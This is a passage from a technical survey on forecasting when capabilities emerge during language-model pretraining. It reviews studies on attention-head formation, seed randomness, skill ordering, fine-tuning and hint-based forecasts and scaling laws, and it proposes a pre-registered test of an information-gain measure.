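Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one task, the input is a string of 16 binary digits. Each output digit is 1 if three particular input positions contain an odd number of ones, and the model has to discover which three. The total loss repeatedly stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. Each drop came from the model learning a single output digit, and in the case they examined closely, two attention heads became focused at the same time.

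The number of bits needed to describe a pattern is a poor guide to how long a model takes to find it. Identifying the right three positions out of 16 takes about 9.1 bits, since there are 560 ways to choose them. Identifying the right two out of 32 takes almost the same number, 9.0 bits. A one-layer transformer could learn the 16-digit task, but with 32 digits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps on nearly all patterns except the simplest ones (one relevant position, or all 32). The longer task also has twice as many outputs to learn, but that doesn't explain why the models failed to learn even some of them.

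When the task had 16 digits and each output depended on eight positions, a model learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added a bias that pushed attention toward the correct positions, training finished in under 1,000 steps. Specifying those positions for all 16 outputs takes only about 218 bits.

In another task, the models had to predict how a row of coloured cells would change. Each cell depended only on its immediate neighbours, but longer rows delayed the first drop in loss, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bias, the delay was about 100 steps regardless of row length.

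More attention heads made learning faster on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn one. This would explain why larger models tend to learn sooner and why the timing depends partly on luck. However, the largest Pythia models in the study had 410 million parameters and the capabilities were simple, so more complex ones may depend on something else.

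### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

In an earlier study, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with hundreds of random seeds to see how much luck affects the result at the end of training. The training examples had lengths of up to 35, and the test examples had a length of 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that failed on almost all of them.

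As the models got larger, the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common result still jumped from low to high, which looks like emergence at a particular size. The share rose abruptly only when successful runs first appeared, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width. These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded. No run with a smaller model learned the task, and further increases in size made success more likely.

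The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups.

Pretraining many large language models would have cost too much, so the researchers started with existing Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with different proportions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored at least around 25%, the level of random guessing. The larger models all reached that level with 10% MMLU data.

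This is weaker evidence about pretraining. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test is not giving valid answers, so the split mostly reflects whether a model learned the answer format. Training also left most of each network's parameters unchanged. The larger models made five passes through the data and the smaller ones made two, so size alone may not explain why the larger ones were more reliable.

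### Odds without a date

These results suggest how information gain could rise smoothly while individual capabilities appear suddenly. Suppose unsuccessful runs have a loss of 3 bits on a task's answers and successful runs have a loss of 0.2. As the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls smoothly from 2.72 bits to 0.48. At 50% the average is 1.6 bits, although each run's loss is either 3 bits or 0.2.

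According to the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model learns many separate skills abruptly during a single training run, and together they produce a smooth loss curve. If there are 10,000 equally important skills that appear independently, each with a 50% chance of having appeared by the middle of training, the share learned by then will nearly always be between 49% and 51%. We could therefore predict the total closely, but not whether the model had learned any particular skill.

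Knowing the exact odds that a capability will appear may not be enough to predict when it will appear with useful precision. If a run has a constant 2% chance of finding the right attention pattern in every 1,000 steps, it has a 94% chance of finding it within Pythia's 143,000 steps. The median is about step 34,000, but one run in ten would succeed by about step 5,000 and one in ten would still lack the capability at step 114,000. Real capabilities may not have a constant chance of appearing, and ten Pythia runs per size are too few to determine the distribution.

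Randomness in when a model learns a skill also affects the measured information gain, because the skill adds more bits the later the model learns it. A skill that lowers the average pretraining loss by 0.0005 bits per token adds about 5 million bits if the model learns it after 10 billion tokens, and about 50 million if the model learns it after 100 billion.

A lower overall loss doesn't make every capability appear earlier either. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before training them on web text. This lowered the final loss, and the models tended to learn to complete repeated words earlier, but they did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The comparison used only four random seeds, so it is suggestive at best.

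### The order in which skills appear

Models may acquire skills in a consistent order even if the time at which each skill appears is random. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which different models acquire skills in a similar order and learn simple skills before combinations of them. They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 tasks. These included simple tasks, such as translating a word into French, and composite ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals.

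A skill counts as having appeared at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%. A rank correlation measures how similar the order of skills is in two models, and is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 45 pairs of models, it averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple pronoun questions came early, followed by changes between upper and lower case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Most of the harder or composite tasks came last.

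Part of this agreement may reflect how hard the tasks are rather than when models learn them. If neither of two models ever reaches 80% on a task, that task goes to the end of both lists. When the researchers instead used the point at which each model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues object that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but it means the stable order is the order in which models reach a fixed score on the tasks, not the order in which they start to learn them.

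The evidence that composite tasks appear after their components is mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either component. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in three before both. "No earlier" includes appearing at the same checkpoint, which should be common because the study used only about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to a trillion tokens. A composite task that a model never learns also can't break the expected order, and most models never learned the tasks that involved spelling a word backwards.

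All three composite tasks that were learned before both of their components involved finding a first letter. This may be because the component task is harder than the step it represents. In the task list's examples, the component task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite tasks start from a single word.

Skills can appear in a fairly stable order even if the date each one appears is random. In the waiting-time model, if one skill is ten times as likely as another to appear in any given interval, it comes first about 91% of the time, even though both dates vary widely and neither skill depends on the other. If two skills are equally likely to appear, each comes first half the time. The models in the study differed in size, design and training data, so the results don't show how much the order varies between seeds of the same model.

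### Predicting one learning curve from others

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the learning curves of composite tasks. They represented each task by a function vector, an average of the model's internal activations while it solves the task. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. For a task they had held out, the predicted score at training step t was a weighted sum of the other tasks' scores at the same step:

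predicted score(t) = w₁ × score₁(t) + w₂ × score₂(t) + …

The weights depended on how similar the vectors were. Across nine models, the predictions explained an average of 68% to 84% of the variation in a task's scores during training, with an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points.

This method can reconstruct a learning curve but can't forecast one, because the formula needs the other tasks' scores at the same step it predicts. The vector for the held-out task also came only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a developer can't compute it until the model can do at least some of the task.

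Predictions from simple tasks alone were much less accurate, with an average error 13.5 percentage points higher. Explained variation doesn't fully reflect this error, because a predicted curve can score well if it has the right shape, even if its level is wrong. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the simple tasks explained 86% of the variation, but the predictions were off by an average of 24 points. Knowing when a model learns the parts of a task therefore gives only a rough idea of how well it will do the whole task.

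The order in which models learn skills may be more useful for forecasting. If a new model has learned plurals but not translation, it will probably learn translation next, as earlier models did. Liu and colleagues propose using their tasks to check whether a model is ahead of or behind the usual schedule. This could work for skills that earlier models have learned, but not for an entirely new capability, because its position in the order is unknown.

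### Intrinsic dimension

Some older work looked for a signal in the geometry of a model's activations. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe them without losing information. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates specify any point on it.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, estimated this dimension from distances between neighbours. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly at that scale in d dimensions, the probability that the ratio exceeds x is

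P(ratio > x) = x^(−d)

Ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension, because the median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.07 in ten.

The researchers gave Pythia models 17-word sentences from an artificial grammar and recorded the activations at the last token. In the models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension of these activations fell sharply before about step 1,000. Scores on language and reasoning tests started to rise around that step.

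The fall in intrinsic dimension comes slightly before the rise in scores, but it is not specific enough to give a useful warning. It also happened when the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence. Many things about the model are changing at that stage, including the learning rate, which the Pythia training recipe raises over the first 1,430 steps. A single change near step 1,000 also cannot predict when capabilities will appear that emerge much later and at different times in different runs, as Baherwani and colleagues found in the same family of models.

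A second comparison comes closer to measuring whether models understand sentences. Lee and colleagues varied the number of independent word choices in a sentence from 12 to 3. In coherent text, the intrinsic dimension was about 25 higher with 12 choices than with 3, and this gap persisted through later training. In shuffled text, the gap shrank at around step 1,000, just before the sharpest rise in test scores. They interpret the shrinkage as a sign that the models were starting to extract meaning from whole sentences.

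They also compared the geometry with each dataset's size after gzip compression, a rough estimate of its description length. In most models, this size correlated strongly with the number of linear directions needed to describe the activations, but barely correlated with intrinsic dimension. The correlation with the number of linear directions was already present at the start of training. How well a text compresses with gzip therefore affects a model's activations even before the model has learned anything, so it can't indicate when a capability appears.

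### A formal language and its tipping point

In an artificial language, researchers know exactly which structures there are to learn. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, trained a small GPT-style model on a language with a grammar and rules about which words can go together; for example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The model had to generate sentences freely, put scrambled sentences in order, and write sentences that contained given words.

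The model wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around step 1,000 it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together, and shortly afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling sentences and using given words. It learned which descriptions fit which nouns at around step 10,000, and both tasks improved again after a slight delay.

Here, measures of general structure changed before narrower abilities did. Lubana and colleagues compare these measures to order parameters in physics, which measure the formation of a structure, such as a crystal, that changes many properties of a material at once. But the researchers knew what to measure because they had designed the language. For ordinary text, someone would first have to identify the structure that a future capability depends on.

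They also tried to predict how the date of the last transition would shift. Draw a link between a noun and a property whenever the model has seen them together. If "man" and "lawyer" both appear with "walks", and "man" also appears with "tall", then a chain of links connects "lawyer" to "tall". The model could infer that a lawyer can be tall without having seen an example. Percolation theory describes how such links join up. When there are few links, the words form many small clusters. Once the number of links passes roughly

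√(number of nouns × number of properties)

a large share of the words suddenly belong to one cluster.

If the model collects links at a steady rate, quadrupling the number of properties should double the time to the transition. The model's ability to match descriptions to nouns followed this rule, but its ability to unscramble did not. The time to the unscrambling transition grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties would multiply it by eight. With twice as many nouns, the exponent rose to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this.

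Even where the rule works, it predicts how the timing of the transition shifts, not the step at which it happens. Each class of related words had 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, which puts the threshold at about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. The model had probably seen far more pairs than that by step 10,000. It may need to see a pair many times before it can use the link, and the theory doesn't specify how many. Predicting the transition in one version of the language would therefore require first observing it in another.

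### The local learning coefficient and grokking

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a model's parameters must be set to keep the loss close to its current minimum. Roughly, the share of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For a single parameter w with a loss of w², the acceptable range is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ = 1/4.

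If ε is the tolerated increase in loss, picking out a region that makes up a fraction ε^λ of the possibilities takes λ × log₂(1/ε) bits. Halving ε therefore makes the description λ bits longer. A rising coefficient λ means that the parameters contain a more complex solution.

In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers. They divided the run into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. These stages matched changes in the model's behaviour, from predicting common word pairs to continuing patterns that appeared earlier in the text. The method can find stages without a list of tasks, but it needs enough estimates to show that the coefficient has levelled off. Baherwani and colleagues' attention experiments are more specific because they connect a jump on a particular task to particular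 heads.

Grokking is a sudden improvement in generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. Kenzo Clauw and colleagues, also in 2024, studied it by measuring how groups of neurons share information. Information is redundant if several neurons each contain it, and synergistic if it is available only from several neurons together. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two neurons is active. If each is active half the time, independently of the other, either neuron alone provides no information about the answer, but the two together determine it. Clauw and colleagues found distinct phases in these measures before grokking and argued that the phases can be used to anticipate it.

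It is doubtful that such a signal would carry over to pretraining. Lubana and colleagues point out that explanations of grokking often involve a phase in which the network memorizes its training data perfectly, which is unlikely when the network rarely sees an example twice. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish grokking from the jumps they studied, in which the training loss itself falls suddenly.

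EDL would give no warning of grokking, because after the first pass it can change only when the held-out loss does. For example, a training set might have 1,000 problems, each with 97 equally likely answers, or about 6.6 bits per answer. If the model learns nothing general during the first pass, EDL stays near zero while the held-out loss stays at 6.6 bits, and reaches about 6,600 bits only when the model generalizes and the held-out loss falls to zero.

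### Which quantities change first

| Study | Models | Quantity | Capability | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baherwani and colleagues | Pythia, 14 to 410 million parameters, ten runs per size | Attention patterns | Copying and three other text tasks | In the same interval between checkpoints |
| Zhao and colleagues | Small transformers and partly reset Qwen2.5 models | Share of successful runs | Longer addition problems, multiple-choice questions | Measured only at the end of training |
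| Liu and colleagues | Ten models, 410 million to 13 billion parameters | Scores on component tasks | Composite tasks | Before or at the same checkpoint in 54 of 76 cases |
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters | Intrinsic dimension | General language tests | Slightly before, near step 1,000 |
| Lubana and colleagues | Small GPT-style model | Grammar and word-matching rules | Unscrambling sentences, using given words | Slightly before |
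| Hoogland and colleagues | Two-layer language model | Local learning coefficient | Word pairs, repeated patterns | At about the same time |
| Clauw and colleagues | Small networks | Synergy and redundancy | Grokking | Before |

Simpler skills are the most practical early sign in the table, because a developer can test them at every checkpoint without knowing how the model works inside. But they help very little in predicting when the full capability will appear. A model may learn a component long before it can do the whole task, and in more than a quarter of the cases the skills didn't appear in the expected order.

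Description-length probes could also measure, in bits, how hard it is to read the correct answer from a model's activations. At each checkpoint, researchers would train a small classifier to predict the answer from the activations, as Voita and Titov did for parts of speech, and record the codelength. If the codelength fell while the model still answered wrongly, the model would contain the information before it could use it.

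For copying, such a probe would probably give no warning. A probe can easily read the 9 in the repetition task at its own position from the start, but the model needs it at the end of the prompt, and attention has to move it there. A probe at the end would find little until the right attention pattern appears, which is also when the model starts to answer correctly. Probes seem more promising for a task where the model computes the answer internally before it learns to output it. For such a task, the shortest program that elicits the answer might also get shorter before the model succeeds unaided.

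## Forecasts made before a capability appears

EDL subtracts the final held-out loss, so it cannot be calculated until training ends, which is too late to forecast a capability that appears during the same run. Subtracting the current held-out loss instead gives an earlier value, but that value measures only what the model has learned so far.

Developers can still forecast a large model's capabilities by fine-tuning smaller models, which takes far less time than pretraining the large one. Suppose a developer wants to know when the models in a series will start to solve maths word problems without fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes early checkpoints and smaller models that all fail at these problems, stops each run at the same held-out loss, and calculates its EDL. If stronger models need fewer bits, the developer can extrapolate to the point where a model needs almost none and a short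 prompt should be enough for it to solve the problems.

The runs need a common target because a model that learns nothing also has an EDL near zero. Some early checkpoints may never reach the target, and the developer would have to leave them out.

No published study seems to have tested EDL in this way. The extrapolation would probably be the hardest part. In a hypothetical example, checkpoints with pretraining losses of 2.3, 2.2 and 2.1 nats per token need 9,000, 6,000 and 4,000 bits, and 50 bits counts as almost none. If the requirement keeps falling by a third for every 0.1 nats, it reaches 50 bits at a loss of about 1.0, which may be lower than any model can achieve on ordinary text. If it instead keeps falling by 2,000 bits for every 0.1 nats, as it did between the last two checkpoints, it reaches 50 bits at a loss of about 1.9.

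### Fine-tuning weaker models

The closest method with published tests uses the number of fine-tuning examples instead of bits. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). With a few solved examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or close to chance on all four, while the larger models rose above chance by the end of training.

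Snell and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The score stays flat until the loss L falls to some value E, then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance and A is the steepness of the rise. Fine-tuning moved E to a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task, and more examples moved it further. They described this shift with an "emergence law":

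E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C come from fitting the curve. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives a forecast of the point of emergence without fine-tuning.

They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone and checked it against the larger models. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the point where the capability actually appeared. They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early a forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the forecast worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the capability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

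An error of 0.1 nats in these forecasts can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that emergence would occur once loss fell another 0.15 nats, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, a difference of 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in parameters. The factor should be lower for smaller models, because their loss falls faster with size. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because the released LLaMA 2 series stops at 70 billion parameters.

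The factor for GSM8K is also based on the earliest successful forecast, although a later one, made with more checkpoints, narrowly failed. Larger models were already known to pass all four tests, so the study can't show how often the method would predict a capability that never appears.

Repeating the study with EDL would take little extra work, mainly logging the losses, because Snell and colleagues already fine-tuned many checkpoints on datasets of different sizes. It might also help show whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused. Snell and colleagues leave that question open, and the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* still lists it as unresolved. If the checkpoints just before emergence showed the elicitation signature and much earlier ones showed the teaching signature, that would suggest the ability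 was latent for a while before it appeared.

### Giving the model hints

A newer method makes the test easier instead of training the model. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models varying amounts of help with each problem. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, they combined the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that could see the solution. Two small models that score close to zero without help may score differently with the same hint, which gives the forecaster a trend to extrapolate.

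The forecast comes from a single formula for compute and help together:

score = max(floor, low + (high − low) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the training compute and H is the amount of help. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. In the forecasting formula, a given amount of help always has the same effect as a fixed increase in C. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

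The main experiment used Delphi, a series of models built for studying scale, with training compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Based only on models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the forecast from the version with a stronger model was within 3 percentage points of this score, while an ordinary curve fitted to the unaided scores was 13 points too low. Both forecasts extrapolated a thousandfold in compute, compared with about fourfold for Snell and colleagues.

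Much of this accuracy depended on having several runs per size. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three random seeds at every level of compute except the highest. Across nine forecasts that used different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when they used only one seed per level.

They also tested four families of finished models on AIME problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Over these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The main results leave out cases where every model scored zero on the original test, because the correct forecast there is trivially zero. Those cases matter to a safety team, which needs to know whether the method raises false alarms. The researchers had also looked at how scores varied across whole families, including the large models, before settling on a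 formula.

A forecast in bits could also be based on hints. In 2026 work by Wen and colleagues, a model asks a guide for information, and the model's own predictions determine how many bits each answer contains. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest measuring help by how many of these bits a model is allowed. A forecaster could then track how many bits per problem each model needs and extrapolate to the point where a model needs none. Unlike EDL, this would require no fine-tuning, but it would mix information about the method with information about the particular answer.

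### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some capabilities may be easy to forecast because their sudden appearance comes from how researchers score the test. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scores can make steady improvement look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the argument, contrasting jumps in accuracy with a smooth curve for the underlying loss.

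Take a task whose answer is ten tokens long, and suppose the model gives each correct token the same probability once the earlier ones are right. It gets the whole answer right with that probability raised to the tenth power:

| Probability of each correct token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole answer (bits) | 10.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Completely correct answers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

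The loss falls steadily from the start, while the score barely changes over the first two steps and then rises quickly. Someone who tracked the loss could have predicted the rise.

The format of a question can have a similar effect. In one format, researchers compare the model's loss on each written-out answer, and in another the model names the letter of the right option. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that the first format measures progress reliably across a wide range of model sizes, while models can't handle the second format until they have several billion parameters.

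The scoring method does not explain every jump in performance. Snell and colleagues still saw emergence on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They also point out that people often care about an all-or-nothing result, and a program with one wrong line may be useless even if most of its tokens are right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only the mathematics of the score.

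In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried two continuous scores on MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both improved markedly once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score had also improved somewhat before that, but Du and colleagues say a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

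A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. Suppose it knows nothing about a four-option question. If it puts all its probability on a random option, its average Brier score is 1.5, and if it gives each option 25%, the score is 0.75 (lower is better). Loss can fall in the same way. A model that gives 97% to a random option and 1% to each of the others has an average loss of about 5 bits, compared with 2 bits if it gives each option 25%. A smooth fall from 5 bits to 2 would therefore not show that the capability was about to appear, but the reduction would still count toward EDL.

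### Pretraining loss as a predictor

Any forecast based on information gain has to beat one based on pretraining loss, which takes much less compute to make. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested their checkpoints on 12 datasets. At the same loss, models of different sizes had about the same scores. On eight datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise.

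They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models followed the same curves on the easier datasets but stayed close to chance on the four harder ones. This is consistent with a threshold that models can reach through any combination of size and data.

A developer who knows from one model that maths scores start to rise when the loss falls to 2.2 can use a scaling law to predict when another model, trained on the same data, will reach that loss. But someone must first find this threshold by observing a model that has passed it. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss can't predict all the abilities of models with a lower one. Snell and colleagues try to estimate the threshold from models that haven't reached it.

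A loss of 2.2 also can't simply be carried over to another series of models, because loss depends on the text it is measured on and how the tokenizer divides that text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models pretrained on two different collections of web text. Which group seemed to improve faster on a question-answering test depended on the validation set used to measure loss.

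### Series of small models

Bhagia and colleagues used a loss specific to each task. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute that went into two larger OLMo 2 models. For each forecast, they first predicted the loss on the correct answers with a formula based on model size and data, then converted this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

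For the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the forecasts were within about 2 percentage points on MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), PIQA and Social IQa (questions about social situations). The average error on four other tests was 6.9 points. The worst forecast was for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the method predicted 52.7% for the larger model, which scored 63.8%. The first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy for that loss, so both errors lowered the prediction.

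Bhagia and colleagues used the question format in which small models already make measurable progress and excluded two tests on which the small models did not improve steadily, so their forecasts are not forecasts of emergence.

Such methods work less well on an unselected set of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The 39% figure applies to methods that assume a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so other methods might still forecast the remaining tasks. Even a clean trend may not hold in a different set-up. CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options.

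More recent papers differ on how to improve the predictions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that forecasts through an intermediate loss had higher errors than direct fits of accuracy and were more sensitive to which models went into the fit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops the fixed formula and trains a neural network on the accuracy curves and token-by-token losses of public models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. A low average error may be weak evidence that a method can predict sudden jumps, because the method can do well on most tasks and still miss the few where a capability appears.

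Small models may also mislead because they are hard to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of training settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

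If fine-tuning behaves the same way, this would bias a forecast based on EDL. Bad settings raise EDL, and would do so more often in small models than in large ones. EDL would then appear to fall with scale even if larger models were no closer to having the skill.

### Using public models of many kinds

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models. They collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on standard tests. Three combinations of these scores explained about 97% of the variation between models, and the most important one, roughly a general capability score, explained nearly 80%. Writing the three as S₁, S₂ and S₃, they model performance on a harder task as

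log-odds of an error = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Within a model family, each capability measure S changes in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, but they share the formula that links capability to performance on the harder task.

Having many models helps because a family with only three or four sizes can make a gradual rise look like a jump. Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also published their fitted formulas so that others could test them on future models.

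"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" reports a precise prediction of GPT-4's performance as an agent, based on weaker models. Because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, the paper estimates the model's general capability from its scores on simpler tests. A developer can use this method to estimate how well an existing model will probably do on a harder task. Forecasting the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet requires first predicting its general capability from compute, which adds another source of error.

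Differences among public models can also make the curves look more predictive than they are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the test tasks can make performance seem more predictable, and that this effect is confounded with a model's release date. General capability may also be a poor predictor of a particular skill. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Owen found in 2024 that compute predicted the combined score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on individual tasks.

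### Forecasting the date within a run

All of these methods give the same forecast for two runs that differ only in their random seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict separately for each run when induction would appear, which is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language and checked them far more often than public checkpoints allow.

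An attention head that looks at the previous token formed before induction appeared, with a median lead of 975 steps. Induction also appeared earlier in runs where this head formed earlier (rank correlation 0.977). Howe turned this into a forecast interval 300 steps wide and fixed the rule before testing it on new runs. The forecast was correct in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 out of 10 with a new language.

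Training loss ranked the runs as well as the other signal did, but it predicted the jump only 50 steps ahead, when the jump had practically begun. Correlation alone would have made the two signals look equally useful.

The early signal improves the forecast modestly. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in all 30 runs, so someone who had seen a few of them could have guessed step 6,500 for the next run before its training began and been off by at most 900 steps. Waiting for the attention head to appear narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300.

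Howe also set up training runs in which induction could not develop. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for its own sake, the early signal appeared in all ten of these runs. Requiring a small improvement in copying at the same time as the signal removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between signal and capability, so forecasts based on a fixed number of steps no longer worked. A proportional rule, which placed induction at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared, did better and was correct in all five runs of a further blind test.

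This is a single-author preprint about one simple capability in tiny models, and researchers already knew which attention head to look for. Nobody knows of such a precursor for most capabilities that worry developers. Forecasting from information gain wouldn't require one, which is a good reason to test it in the same way.

### A fair test for information gain

A convincing test would need forecasts that nobody could adjust after seeing the result. One way to run it would be:

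1. Choose the tasks, target scores, fine-tuning settings and extrapolation formula, and publish them before anyone tests the larger models on those tasks.
2. Fine-tune the smaller models on each task and calculate the number of bits they need. Use several seeds at every size, because emergence depends partly on chance, as Baherwani and colleagues found.
3. For each task, state the probability that the capability will appear at all and a range for the compute or pretraining loss at which it will.
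4. Make the same forecasts from the same models using loss alone, the number of fine-tuning examples and hints.
5. Test the larger models, then compare how often each method's ranges were correct, how wide they were, how far ahead they came and how many false alarms there were.

Some of the tasks should be ones that pretraining can't teach, such as recalling a secret code name that appears nowhere in the pretraining data. Forecasts based on information gain are especially likely to get these tasks wrong. Fine-tuning could teach any checkpoint the code name "Kestrel" with about 15 bits, so a rule that treats a small number of bits as a sign of imminent emergence would immediately produce a false alarm. But the number of bits would stay about the same from one checkpoint to the next, so a forecast based on how fast that number falls could avoid the mistake.

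Loss is a hard baseline to beat because EDL is a sum of losses and may largely follow the model's loss on the task before fine-tuning. EDL adds information only if it distinguishes checkpoints with the same starting loss. In principle it can, since the eight-example runs A and B used earlier had the same starting and final losses but different EDL. The test would have to determine whether such differences predict which checkpoint is closer to showing the capability unaided.

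A comparison of forecasting methods should also account for compute. Measuring EDL at ten checkpoints, with six dataset sizes, five samples of the data and four learning rates, takes 1,200 fine-tuning runs for a single task. Measuring loss takes almost no compute, and using hints requires no training. If EDL forecasts were only slightly better, a developer might do better to spend the same compute on more seeds or a somewhat larger model.

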